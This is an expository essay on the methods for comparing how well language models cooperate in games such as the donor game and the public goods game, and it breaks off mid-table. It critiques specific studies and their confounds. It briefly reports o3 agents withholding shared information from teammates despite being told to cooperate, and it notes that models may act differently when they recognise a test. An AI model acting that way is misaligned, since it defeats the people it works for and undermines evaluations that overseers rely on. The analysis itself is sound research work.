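# Comparing how well language models cooperate: why simple comparisons mislead and which controls are needed

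## What a cooperation score is and how a comparison can go wrong

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers call it an agent when they let it act for someone, for example by booking a table, bargaining over a price or changing shared code. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and the people they act for have a stake in whether both sides gain or one exploits the other. Researchers have therefore tested language models with games that economists and biologists already used to study cooperation among people, and many publish the results as a ranking of models.

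*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) defines cooperation fairly narrowly, as taking actions that lead to mutual benefit despite a chance to gain individually at others' expense. Without that temptation there would be little to measure, because any agent that could work out the payoffs would choose the mutually beneficial action anyway.

### Three games

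The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of these games. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds, so each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Steady cooperation also scores higher than taking turns exploiting each other, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 points per round.

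The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m* and divides it equally, so a player ends with *e* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions). The game is a dilemma when *m* is between 1 and *n*. With four players, 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6, each player ends with 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player, whom economists call a free rider, ends with 44 and the others end with 24 each.

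In the donor game, which some papers call the donation game, one player can give up an amount *c* (the cost) to give another player a larger benefit *b*. The recipient may never get the chance to help the donor in return, so cooperation has to depend on reputation. People help those who have a record of helping others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. One simple rule is to give only to players whose record is good enough. Vallinder and Hughes explain that this rule holds up against plain free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. If the benefit is twice the cost, donors would need to know the recipient's record more than half the time.

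However, players who give to everybody, deserving or not, earn just as much as players who follow the rule, and once these unconditional givers become common, free riders can return. Under more stable norms, a donor must know why someone refused to give. Refusing should damage a player's reputation when the recipient is generous, but not when the recipient is a known free rider.

### What the score counts

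The most common score is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the cooperative action. A player who cooperates in 60 of 100 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma has a rate of 60%. The other two games often let players give any amount, so researchers tend to report either the average share given or how much the players have at the end, which is a different quantity.

How closely models match people can also depend on which round is measured. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models in a public goods game. In the first round, eight of them contributed amounts within a margin around human play that the researchers had set in advance. In the final round, none did. Human contributions fall over the course of such a game, but seven of the models gave more in the final round than in the first,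 three gave the same amount, and only one gave less.

A run is one complete, independent play of a game or simulation. Runs of the same model differ because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely word. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices so that someone else can repeat the run exactly, to the extent that the software supports it. The configuration is everything fixed in a test apart from the model, namely the game, payoffs, prompt, partners and settings.

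In self-play, every player in a game is a copy of the same model. Much of the literature uses self-play in what can be called a single-model comparison. Each model plays alone or with its own copies, in one configuration, and the researchers attribute the difference in scores to the model. The method is cheap and easy to explain, but it leaves a lot of room for error, as one influential example shows.

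### Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in the donor game

In December 2024, Vallinder (an independent researcher) and Hughes (Google DeepMind) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o to test whether a "society" of agents could develop cooperative norms over several generations. The generations represent the way companies release new models and users drop agents that do badly.

Each society had 12 agents, all running on the same model. Every agent began with 10 units of a resource and wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. The agents then played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. The recipient received double what the donor gave up. No agent met the same partner twice, so none could pay back a favour directly, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. The prompt gave them the goal of owning as many units as possible after the final round.

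Before deciding, a donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that donation had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After the 12 rounds, the richer half of the society survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own, and the next generation began. A run lasted 10 generations. Vallinder and Hughes made five runs per model at a temperature of 0.8 and did not fix seeds because not every provider's software allowed it.

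Whoever receives in the last round has an advantage, so the researchers ran each generation's game twice, making every agent a final-round recipient once. They then selected survivors by their average result across the two games.

Claude came first, Gemini second and GPT-4o last. Claude's average rose across the generations, Gemini showed no clear trend, and all five GPT-4o runs declined. In the three-page conference version, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plotted Claude's runs on a scale up to 6,000 units, Gemini's on a scale up to 600 and GPT-4o's on a scale up to 40.

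Those numbers look like a chasm, but they are average final resources and not cooperation rates. Donations double and recipients later donate from what they received, so generosity compounds. Suppose every donor always gave the same share of its holdings. The average after 12 rounds would then be:

| Share given each time | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | about 53 |
| 50% | about 394 |
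| 75% | about 3,480 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

On the same arithmetic, an average of 6,000 corresponds to giving about 81% each time, 600 to about 55% and 40 to about 21%. The highest and lowest tops of the three scales therefore differ by a factor of 150, while the corresponding percentages differ by a factor of less than four. Real agents vary their donations, so these percentages are not estimates of what any model did. But they suggest that how much more cooperative Claude is depends on the measure used.

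### Two of the five Claude runs failed

The average also hides how much runs of the same model differed. Two of the five Claude societies never built up cooperation. Their agents gave away on average 44% and 47% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three societies that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes propose that a society will end in mutual defection if its early generosity is below some threshold.

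That could well be right, since small early differences have nine more generations in which to grow. But the evidence is thin. Two failures would fall on the two lowest starting averages one time in ten by chance alone, and five runs leave Claude's failure rate very uncertain. Someone who ran Claude only once might easily have seen a failure and reported a different result. The paper's discussion describes Claude as "reliably" generating cooperative communities, which seems too strong given this evidence.

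Cost was not much of an obstacle to doing more runs. A run cost $10.21 for Claude, $6.90 for GPT-4o and $0.09 for Gemini, so the main comparison cost about $86, and a hundred Gemini runs would have cost $9. The supplement adds ten Claude runs under the same settings, but no matching runs for GPT-4o or Gemini.

Vallinder and Hughes looked at the best run of each model to see why Claude's societies did better on average. One of the three explanations they considered was that Claude's agents start out more generous. They did, but they were only slightly more generous than Gemini's. Another was that Claude's agents are better at withholding donations from free riders, so that generous agents survive more often. The data suggested this too, but the effect looked weak.

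The remaining explanation, which biologists would call a mutation bias, is a more serious problem for the comparison. New agents rewrite the survivors' advice. If Claude tends to make any such advice more generous and GPT-4o tends to make it more cautious, Claude's donations would rise and GPT-4o's would fall even if survival had nothing to do with behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes found that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, which is consistent with this bias. They said that ruling it out would take a further experiment, testing new strategies against a fixed background population.

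### The checks and the caveats

Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 and to 3, and in both cases Claude still rose, Gemini stayed roughly flat and GPT-4o fell. So the ranking does not depend on one particular multiplier. The information that donors saw mattered more. When the trail covered one step instead of three, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. This fits the theory that norms are stable only if donors can distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one, although the longer trail may also help simply by giving donors more information about how everyone else behaves.

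Adding one rule affected the models differently. In this variant, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and their societies became somewhat richer than without the rule. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and their societies became much poorer. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65%, and their societies' wealth barely changed. The models ranked in the same order with or without the rule, but the gaps between them depended on whether the experimenters included it.

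Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers one game, and models may behave differently in others. Each society consists of identical agents, whereas real ones will be mixed. Vallinder and Hughes did not search widely over prompts, and a different prompt could affect the models in different ways. A game may also be common in one model's training data and rare in another's, in which case part of the difference between the models would come from familiarity.

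They reply that the experiments still "falsify the claim that LLMs are universally capable of evolving human-like cooperative behavior." One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, and five GPT-4o societies in decline seem to provide one. This reply is strongest if "capable" means "does so in a setting like this one". If it means that the model could do so under some prompt, the five declines don't settle the matter, because a test of what a model tends to do doesn't necessarily test what it is able to do. In either sense, the conclusion that not all models cooperate is much weaker than the ranking. To claim that Claude is more cooperative than GPT-4o, one has to show that the order would hold under other reasonable configurations.

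### What later work added

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o have been replaced several times, so the 2024 ranking is too old to use for choosing a model today. The design is still worth studying because later researchers have targeted its weaknesses.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the possible mutation bias most directly, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They built populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave them multiplication problems for 25 rounds. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and new agents replaced bankrupt ones. Each new agent's prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a neutral condition, they removed agents and copied prompts at random, so that performance had no effect on survival. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, so the rise in the first market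 can't all be credited to selection.

With ten runs per condition, the rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), and Pilgrim and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out some bias. The market's final accuracy was still significantly higher than the neutral condition's, so selection had some effect. But about half of the apparent improvement also appeared in the neutral condition, where selection could not have caused it. The experiment used a single model and an arithmetic task, so it does not retest the donor game, but it does show that the donor game lacked a control in which survivors are chosen at random. If Claude's donations still rose under that control, the cause would be the way Claude rewrites advice.

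Another objection, raised in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among agents, is that Vallinder and Hughes used a game with a finite number of rounds, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the last round, a donor can gain nothing later by giving, so it does best to give nothing. That removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first round. On this view, GPT-4o's agents, whose prompt told them to maximise their own units, were arguably just playing well. The objection is somewhat weaker because the agents did not know when the game would end, so they could not reason backwards from a known last round. Even so, a low score is not necessarily a defect.

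Group size and the choice of game can change the result of a comparison. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three social dilemmas and reported evolutionary results over 100 independent runs. Selfish strategies came to dominate large groups in all three games. In groups of four, cooperation partly recovered in the public goods game and in a game about a shared resource, but not in one about averting a collective risk.

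A model's score can also depend on which other models it plays with. In one analysis in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, the model Qwen-30B came second-best in an evenly mixed population but second-worst after the population had shifted towards the models that earned more. The models in that benchmark also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data.

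*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how norms emerge among agents, compared a standard prompt that gave each agent a numerical tendency to cooperate with a minimal prompt that did not. The effect of the change varied in size from model to model, with no consistent pattern across model families. A researcher who tests only one prompt therefore cannot assume that another would change every model's score in the same way.

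### Rival explanations

Before crediting a difference in scores to the models themselves, a comparison has to rule out the following:

- Chance may have produced the gap, especially if each model had only a handful of runs.
- One model may have misread the rules or got the sums wrong, so that its low score reflects confusion and not unwillingness.
- The models may have run under unequal settings, such as different temperatures or different amounts of room to reason.
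- Each model may have faced different partners, which happens automatically in self-play because every model meets only itself.
- The order may hold only for this game, these payoffs, this group size or this amount of information about others.
- The wording of the prompt may happen to suit one model, even though a paraphrase would leave every rule and goal the same.
- A story, a moral tone or an assigned character may have prompted the behaviour more than the incentives did.
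- Superficial features such as the names of the actions, the size of the numbers or the language of the prompt may sway some models more than others.
- One model may have met the game, or published results about it, in training and be repeating a familiar answer.
- The surrounding procedure may push scores up or down by itself, as a biased rewriting of strategies would.
- The chosen measure may stretch a small difference in behaviour into a large difference in score, or catch the models at an unrepresentative moment.

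## Decide whether the test measures ability or willingness

A model that cannot work out the payoffs may get the same low score as a model that understands them and keeps everything for itself. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent access to a shared budget needs to know which caused the score, because clearer instructions may fix confusion but not selfishness.

*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates what a system can do with others (capabilities) from what it tends to do (propensities). Predicting what a partner will do next is a capability, and spite is a propensity. Many of the capabilities are dual-use because an agent that predicts its partners well can help them or exploit them.

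A model with a strong cooperative propensity may still refuse to cooperate with some partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and lets others exploit it. A cooperation rate of 100% could therefore be a warning sign, depending on the partners.

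There is also a third way to get a low score, which is to obey the prompt, as GPT-4o's agents may have done in the donor game. What a low score means depends on the goal:

| Goal in the prompt | Why a model that understands the rules might still score low |
|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | It did what the prompt asked |
| Maximise the group's total | It disregarded the prompt, or it planned or acted badly |
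| No goal stated | It fell back on habits from training, or guessed at a goal |

Running the same game under all three goals is an easy way to find out how much of a model's score comes from obedience. If a model gives a lot under the group goal but little under the selfish goal, the low score is weak evidence of how willing it is to help when asked.

### One score is one point on a curve

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that abilities and propensities are both dispositions, meaning facts about what a system would do under certain conditions. For example, a wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks.

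They compare the average score on a benchmark to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight things into the cup, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, and counting how many react. If five react, the tea is "62.5%" hot. Hotter tea would get a higher score, but the score also depends on which eight things happened to be used.

Their alternative is to estimate a function, *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), where *v* is the behaviour of interest, *π* is the features of the situation and *θ* is the properties of the system. The researcher keeps the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. The function describes an ability if the probability depends on how demanding the task is, and a propensity if it depends on the incentives.

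In the donor game, the experimenter could make the record of past donations harder to read without changing its content, and could separately increase how much a donor gives up to help. A model that stops giving to the right people when the record gets harder to read has an ability problem, while one that stops giving when it has to give up more is responding to incentives. The ranking of two models could easily reverse as either factor changes.

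Some changes to a test affect both difficulty and incentive. The longer record of past donations in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment gave donors more to process, but it also gave them better reasons to refuse free riders. Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to rate each task feature on a scale before testing, because otherwise "difficult" just means whatever the model failed at. They admit that nobody has a mature theory of which features matter for AI systems, so a researcher may vary the wrong ones. Even so, testing every combination of two difficulty levels and two incentive levels would be more informative than a single average.

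### Ten agents who can help for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made the most direct attempt to separate ability from willingness in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* They removed the temptation that defines a social dilemma, so that helping leaves the helper no worse off and there is no selfish reason to refuse.

Ten copies of one model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as the sales data for a certain quarter, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. During its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. Agents keep a copy of whatever they send, and a public directory lists who holds what. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits.

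The prompt instructs every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. An agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, and the group's revenue is the sum over all ten agents, so sending a piece can raise the group's revenue but never changes the sender's own. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to send or withhold pieces, while an obedient one would send every piece requested.

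To find out what score was possible, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that asks for every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits every task as soon as it is ready. An agent that asks in one round can submit by the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents would finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204, which is the perfect-play ceiling. This is slightly more than the estimate because pieces spread among the agents and later tasks need fewer requests.

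The researchers then ran each of eight models five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the ceiling, with 161 tasks completed (78.9%). OpenAI's o3 completed 34.4 tasks (16.9%), while the smaller and less capable o3-mini completed 102.8 (50.4%). Newer models have since replaced all eight.

The evidence for any general relation between capability and cooperation is weak, although the title suggests that capability might even harm cooperation. Across eight models, the correlation between a model's standing in a popular public ranking and its score was 0.16. With so few models, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or close to zero.

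### Automating one side of the exchange

A model could score low at baseline because it doesn't ask for missing pieces, doesn't answer requests or doesn't submit its tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore automated requests and answers separately. With automatic requests, the software asks the right agents for every missing piece in every round, and the model decides whether to answer. The researchers treat this score as a measure of cooperation. With automatic fulfilment, the software answers every request truthfully, and the model only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. They treat this score as a measure of competence.

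| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

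Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both score low at baseline, but for different reasons. When the software makes requests on its behalf, Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from 30.5% to 86.4%, so it evidently sends information and submits tasks well enough. Its weakness is in making requests, which automatic fulfilment doesn't fix (25.6%). Automatic requests barely change o3's score (15.2%), but automatic fulfilment raises it to 94.9%, so o3 can make requests and submit tasks well when it doesn't have to handle requests from others. GPT-4.1-mini stays low in both conditions, so a low baseline score from this model is poor evidence of unwillingness.

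The agents' written reasoning supports the diagnosis for o3. The prompt required each agent to record private thoughts in every round, and the researchers searched these for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none of those from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the game involves no bargaining. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's choices, but here it fits the behaviour.

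### Why o3-mini does not fit

The paper groups o3-mini with o3 as a model that can do the work but withholds information. However, o3-mini's response rate in the baseline condition (roughly the share of requests that get a truthful answer) was 94.6%, the second-highest of the eight models. A model with that response rate does not seem unwilling to share, and it is even less clear why automating its requests would cut its output by two thirds.

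Automatic requests don't isolate willingness, because the model still has to submit its own tasks. In that condition, o3-mini submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it already held all four pieces, down from 95.4% at baseline. The figure was 42.6% for o3 and 70.5% for GPT-5-mini. Refusing to help others cannot explain why a model doesn't submit its own tasks when they are ready. Under automatic fulfilment, all three models submitted nearly all such tasks.

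The response rate also fell, from 94.6% to 76.5%, and small failures add up when a task needs four pieces. If each piece had an independent 76.5% chance of arriving, all four would arrive about 34% of the time. Multiplying by the 60.7% of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted gives about 21%, not far from the 17.2% of possible tasks it actually finished. This is only a rough illustration, because agents can repeat a request and several agents may hold the same piece.

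Overload is a plausible alternative explanation. The software repeats requests for missing pieces in every round, so unanswered requests pile up, and each answer must state the right recipient, the exact name of the piece and its value. A model that struggles with a long queue might send less and also forget to submit. Its private thoughts fit overload better than deliberate withholding, since only 0.1% of them contained the phrases that were so common in o3's. That count comes from runs that went poorly, with an average of 27.2 finished tasks.

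The response rate can exceed 100% because it also counts information that nobody asked for, so 94.6% doesn't strictly mean that 94.6% of requests got an answer. An appendix also gives o3-mini a response rate of 70.5% for what appears to be the same set of baseline runs, with no explanation of the difference.

Yadav and colleagues also gave agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they shared. With the bonus, o3's output nearly tripled to 100 tasks, while o3-mini's rose by only 19.6%. This is weaker evidence that o3 had been unwilling than it looks, because o3's response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%. The share of ready tasks that it submitted rose more, from 44.6% to 77.4%, although a bonus for sharing gives no direct reason to expect that increase.

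Another intervention told the models the best policy, which was to ask for what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output, a larger gain than the bonus produced. The researchers treat the intervention as help for models that lack competence, although their decomposition had classified GPT-5-mini as unwilling. The instruction addresses both problems, so an improvement doesn't show which one a model had.

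In this decomposition, a model that scores high with automatic requests is willing and able to share, and a model that scores high with automatic fulfilment can ask and submit. A low score with automatic requests is ambiguous. A cleaner test would automate both requests and submissions, so that the model only has to send. The experimenter could then vary the queue length and the bonus size separately. A response rate that fell as the queue grew would suggest a lack of ability, and one that rose with the bonus would suggest a lack of willingness.

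### The case against another prisoner's dilemma

Tests with a real conflict of interest should be even harder to interpret than tests where a model gives up nothing by helping. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that researchers should largely stop using simulated dilemmas to evaluate agents.

Tilli objects mainly that we learn little about complex situations from a simple game, and that it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability in a complex one. Current models also respond strongly to framing that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and the classic games were probably in their training data. They may behave differently because they recognise a test.

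She adds that language models are not very strategic or goal-directed. If a model cooperates because it failed to detect a chance to exploit its partner, the result is falsely reassuring, since a more competent successor might detect it. Her claim about models' strategic ability relies on work from 2024 and is the part of her argument most likely to go out of date. However capable models become, a test still has to show why a model cooperated before anyone can predict what it will do elsewhere.

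More realistic stories don't solve the problem by themselves, because a researcher who replaces a payoff table with a story about two colleagues may no longer know which game the models are playing. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) had paid workers and a language model write everyday scenarios that were supposed to match particular games. Both sets were of mediocre quality. People and a model then judged whether the scenarios had the intended structure, and the results were mixed and depended on the game.

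Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into component properties and studying each one with many different tasks. Her list has five groups:

- basic motivations, such as altruism, spite and patience
- understanding of oneself and others, including the ability to judge who is trustworthy
- communication and commitment, such as keeping promises, persuading and deceiving
- the ability to recognise social norms and the tendency to follow or enforce them
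- strategic behaviour, such as looking for outcomes that benefit everyone and resisting exploitation

Researchers would need to find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and then measure how much of it a given agent has. This fits well with the view of Voudouris and colleagues, because the relevant conditions are easier to vary for promise-keeping than for cooperation in general.

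The weakness of the proposal is that it requires knowing which properties matter. Tilli concedes that a missing or badly defined property might undermine earlier results, and that properties overlap. She would therefore keep simulations for testing predictions, such as whether agents with a certain set of properties cooperate. This is a fairly large exception, because without those simulations nobody could tell whether high scores on the properties predict cooperation.

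### Do games predict teamwork?

The strongest reply to Tilli would be evidence that a model's behaviour in games predicts how it behaves in real work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, claim to have found such evidence. They tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in six games. Then they had teams built from each model share a budget while analysing a dataset and writing a scientific report. Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

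In the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and receive twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. In the shared-resource game, each player takes up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and the remainder is tripled and divided equally. One version lets players pay to punish members of their own group who take too much. In the O-ring game, players withdraw units from a common pool to improve their own part of a team product, and one very poor part ruins the whole product.

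The table shows how much a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each behaviour, after the researchers controlled for model size and several ability tests.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Amount taken, shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
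| Amount taken, with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution, collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawal, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Contribution to own group, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Contributing to one's group in the public goods game goes with less accurate and less complete reports, while taking more from the shared resource goes with higher quality. If cooperative models made better teammates, we would expect positive signs for generous behaviour throughout and negative signs for greedy behaviour. The values +0.651 and −0.520 are also suspiciously large for a scale from 0 to 1. Large opposite effects for two similar behaviours often mean that the statistics cannot separate them.

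Only O-ring withdrawal has a consistent direction across all three outcomes, and it is not clearly selfish. Withdrawing units costs the player and improves the team's product. If each of the ten players withdraws 5 units, every team's output is about 23, below the required 50, and everyone fails. If they each withdraw 6, output is about 54 and everyone succeeds. Withdrawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful beyond that. The paper describes high withdrawal as using up shared resources in one place and as pulling out of joint work in another.

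The sample is also smaller than it looks. The data have 3,473 rows, one for each combination of model and condition, but a model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its rows, so the comparison effectively rests on 41 models. The paper's equation has no term for differences specific to each model, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Kumar and colleagues claim only a "predictive association", not a causal effect.

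One of their experiments does change behaviour directly, by prompting agents to think about what others might be thinking. This moved the agents' play closer to the best outcome for the group. In the science tasks, the same kind of prompt made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. This suggests that making a model more cooperative in a game doesn't necessarily make it a better teammate.

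Games could still be useful for screening, even if they predict only modestly, because a full set of six took a median of 1.5 minutes in the study, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. A more convincing test would fit the relationship on some model families and use it to predict the reports of the others.

The study also shows that a model can score high without cooperating. Several small models chose numbers close to 10 in three different games. This was almost perfect cooperation in the weakest-link game, almost complete greed in the shared-resource game, and far more than the group needed in the collective-risk game. The researchers conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games. Someone who ran only the weakest-link game might have mistaken them for excellent cooperators.

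### What to settle before the first run

The test designer should first write down the construct, meaning exactly what the test is supposed to measure, and what result would count against it. "Cooperativeness" is too vague, but "shares information on request when it loses nothing by sharing" and "keeps giving when it loses twice as much by giving" are specific enough to test. The designer should also specify whether the construct concerns the model alone or the model with a particular system prompt and set of tools, because changing either may change the result.

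The next step is to choose the goal that the prompt will give the model, and to report it word for word. A test of ability should tell the model to pursue the shared goal, so that reluctance is less likely to affect the result. A test of willingness should give the model a real choice, and it helps to compare versions with no stated goal, a selfish goal and a shared goal. Results from the selfish goal alone can show how models behave under that instruction, but they shouldn't be described as the models' general character.

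A comprehension check comes next. The instructions in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) include a payoff table and a worked example. If a player and a neighbour both choose GREEN, each gets 7. If one chooses BROWN and the other GREEN, the BROWN player gets 10 and the GREEN player gets 0. If both choose BROWN, neither gets anything. A GREEN player with three GREEN neighbours and one BROWN neighbour therefore earns 21.

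A useful question would change the example so that the model can't copy the answer. For instance, how much would the player earn by choosing BROWN instead, and how much would the neighbours lose? The player would earn 30, a gain of 9, and the neighbours would lose 31 between them. A model that gets both numbers right can work out both the player's incentive to choose BROWN and the harm to the neighbours.

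It is best to ask such questions in a separate conversation, because a quiz just before the game might influence how the model plays. They should be repeated with different numbers, since a model may get one right by luck. A model that passes may still not use its knowledge during play. A later test with contributions that cannot help anyone can catch some of the remaining confusion. Models that fail should stay in the report with a note, because leaving them out without saying so would change what the ranking covers.

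These checks can also expose the experimenter's mistakes. The public goods prompt printed by Kumar and colleagues describes a group of eight members, but the game has two groups of five. If the models saw that text, they could not have worked out the payoffs, however well they understood it.

The last step is to establish the ceiling by running a simple program that pursues the stated goal under the same rules and timing as the models. The program has to be run again whenever the configuration changes. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, for example, the ceiling was 100 tasks for 10 rounds, 204 for 20 and 314 for 30. Formulas can be wrong. Kumar and colleagues give the fair contribution in their collective-risk game as 1.25 units per round, but 100 units divided among ten players and ten rounds is 1 unit each per round.

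A score in a social dilemma should be compared with both the best result for the group and the result when every player is selfish. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, these are 32 and 20 units per player, so an average of 26 is halfway between them. A player that chooses at random is a useful third comparison. If a model does no better than a random player, there is little reason to call it either cooperative or selfish.

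## Choose the models and hold their settings equal

Suppose GPT-4o puts more into a common pot than o1-mini, another OpenAI model. o1-mini is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of working, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. Reasoning could have lowered its contributions, but o1-mini is also newer, probably smaller, and had different post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave and follow instructions. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes models selfish. If the second model came from another company, the developer would be another possible cause.

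With only two models, each of these differences lines up perfectly with the difference in scores, so no amount of data from those two models can separate their effects. More runs strengthen the evidence only for claims about the two models themselves, such as "GPT-4o contributes more than o1-mini in this configuration." The sample size for a claim about a class, such as "reasoning models contribute less," is the number of models, and a thousand runs of o1-mini still cover only one. For the same reason, Yadav and colleagues' eight models could show little about capability in general.

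The choice of models depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two products needs to test only those two, in the versions and settings they would use. A claim about a class of models requires several models on each side, preferably from several developers, because models from one company probably share data and training methods and tend to resemble each other.

### Twenty-five models from seven developers

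In an unusually wide comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, ten of which he counts as cooperation games. The ten include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Games typically lasted ten rounds with the same partner, and the prompt gave the number of rounds.

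Averaged over the ten cooperation games, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games about coordination and strategic depth. But the average mixes rather different games. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, for example, a lower rate is not necessarily worse. A lone defector gets 7 points, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

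Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, reasoning or generation, but supports this with descriptive averages and no formal test. The four larger Claude models fall between 69.0% and 71.5%, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%.

In his table of rates, developer accounts for about 40% of the variance among the 25 models, but sorting them into seven groups at random would account for about 25% on average. A standard test gives a p-value above 0.1. The developer's true effect could be large, but these 25 averages don't show that it is.

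Splitting the models by experiment explains almost as much of the variance in cooperation rates. Affonso ran two experiments. In one, 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted partners (programs that follow a fixed rule), with five trials per pairing. In the other, nine more expensive models played only the scripted partners, with one trial per pairing. The average cooperation rate was 30% in the first group and 55% in the second. This split accounts for 36% of the variance, whereas a random split into two groups of the same sizes would account for about 4%.

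Nobody can tell from these data whether the expensive models cooperated more because they were more capable or because they had different partners. Anthropic's two cheaper entries (Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extra reasoning) were in the first experiment, and its four larger models were in the second. Affonso suggests that the gap of about 30 points between the two groups is consistent with more capable models cooperating more.

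Some of it probably comes from the partners:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 68.5% | 92.8% |
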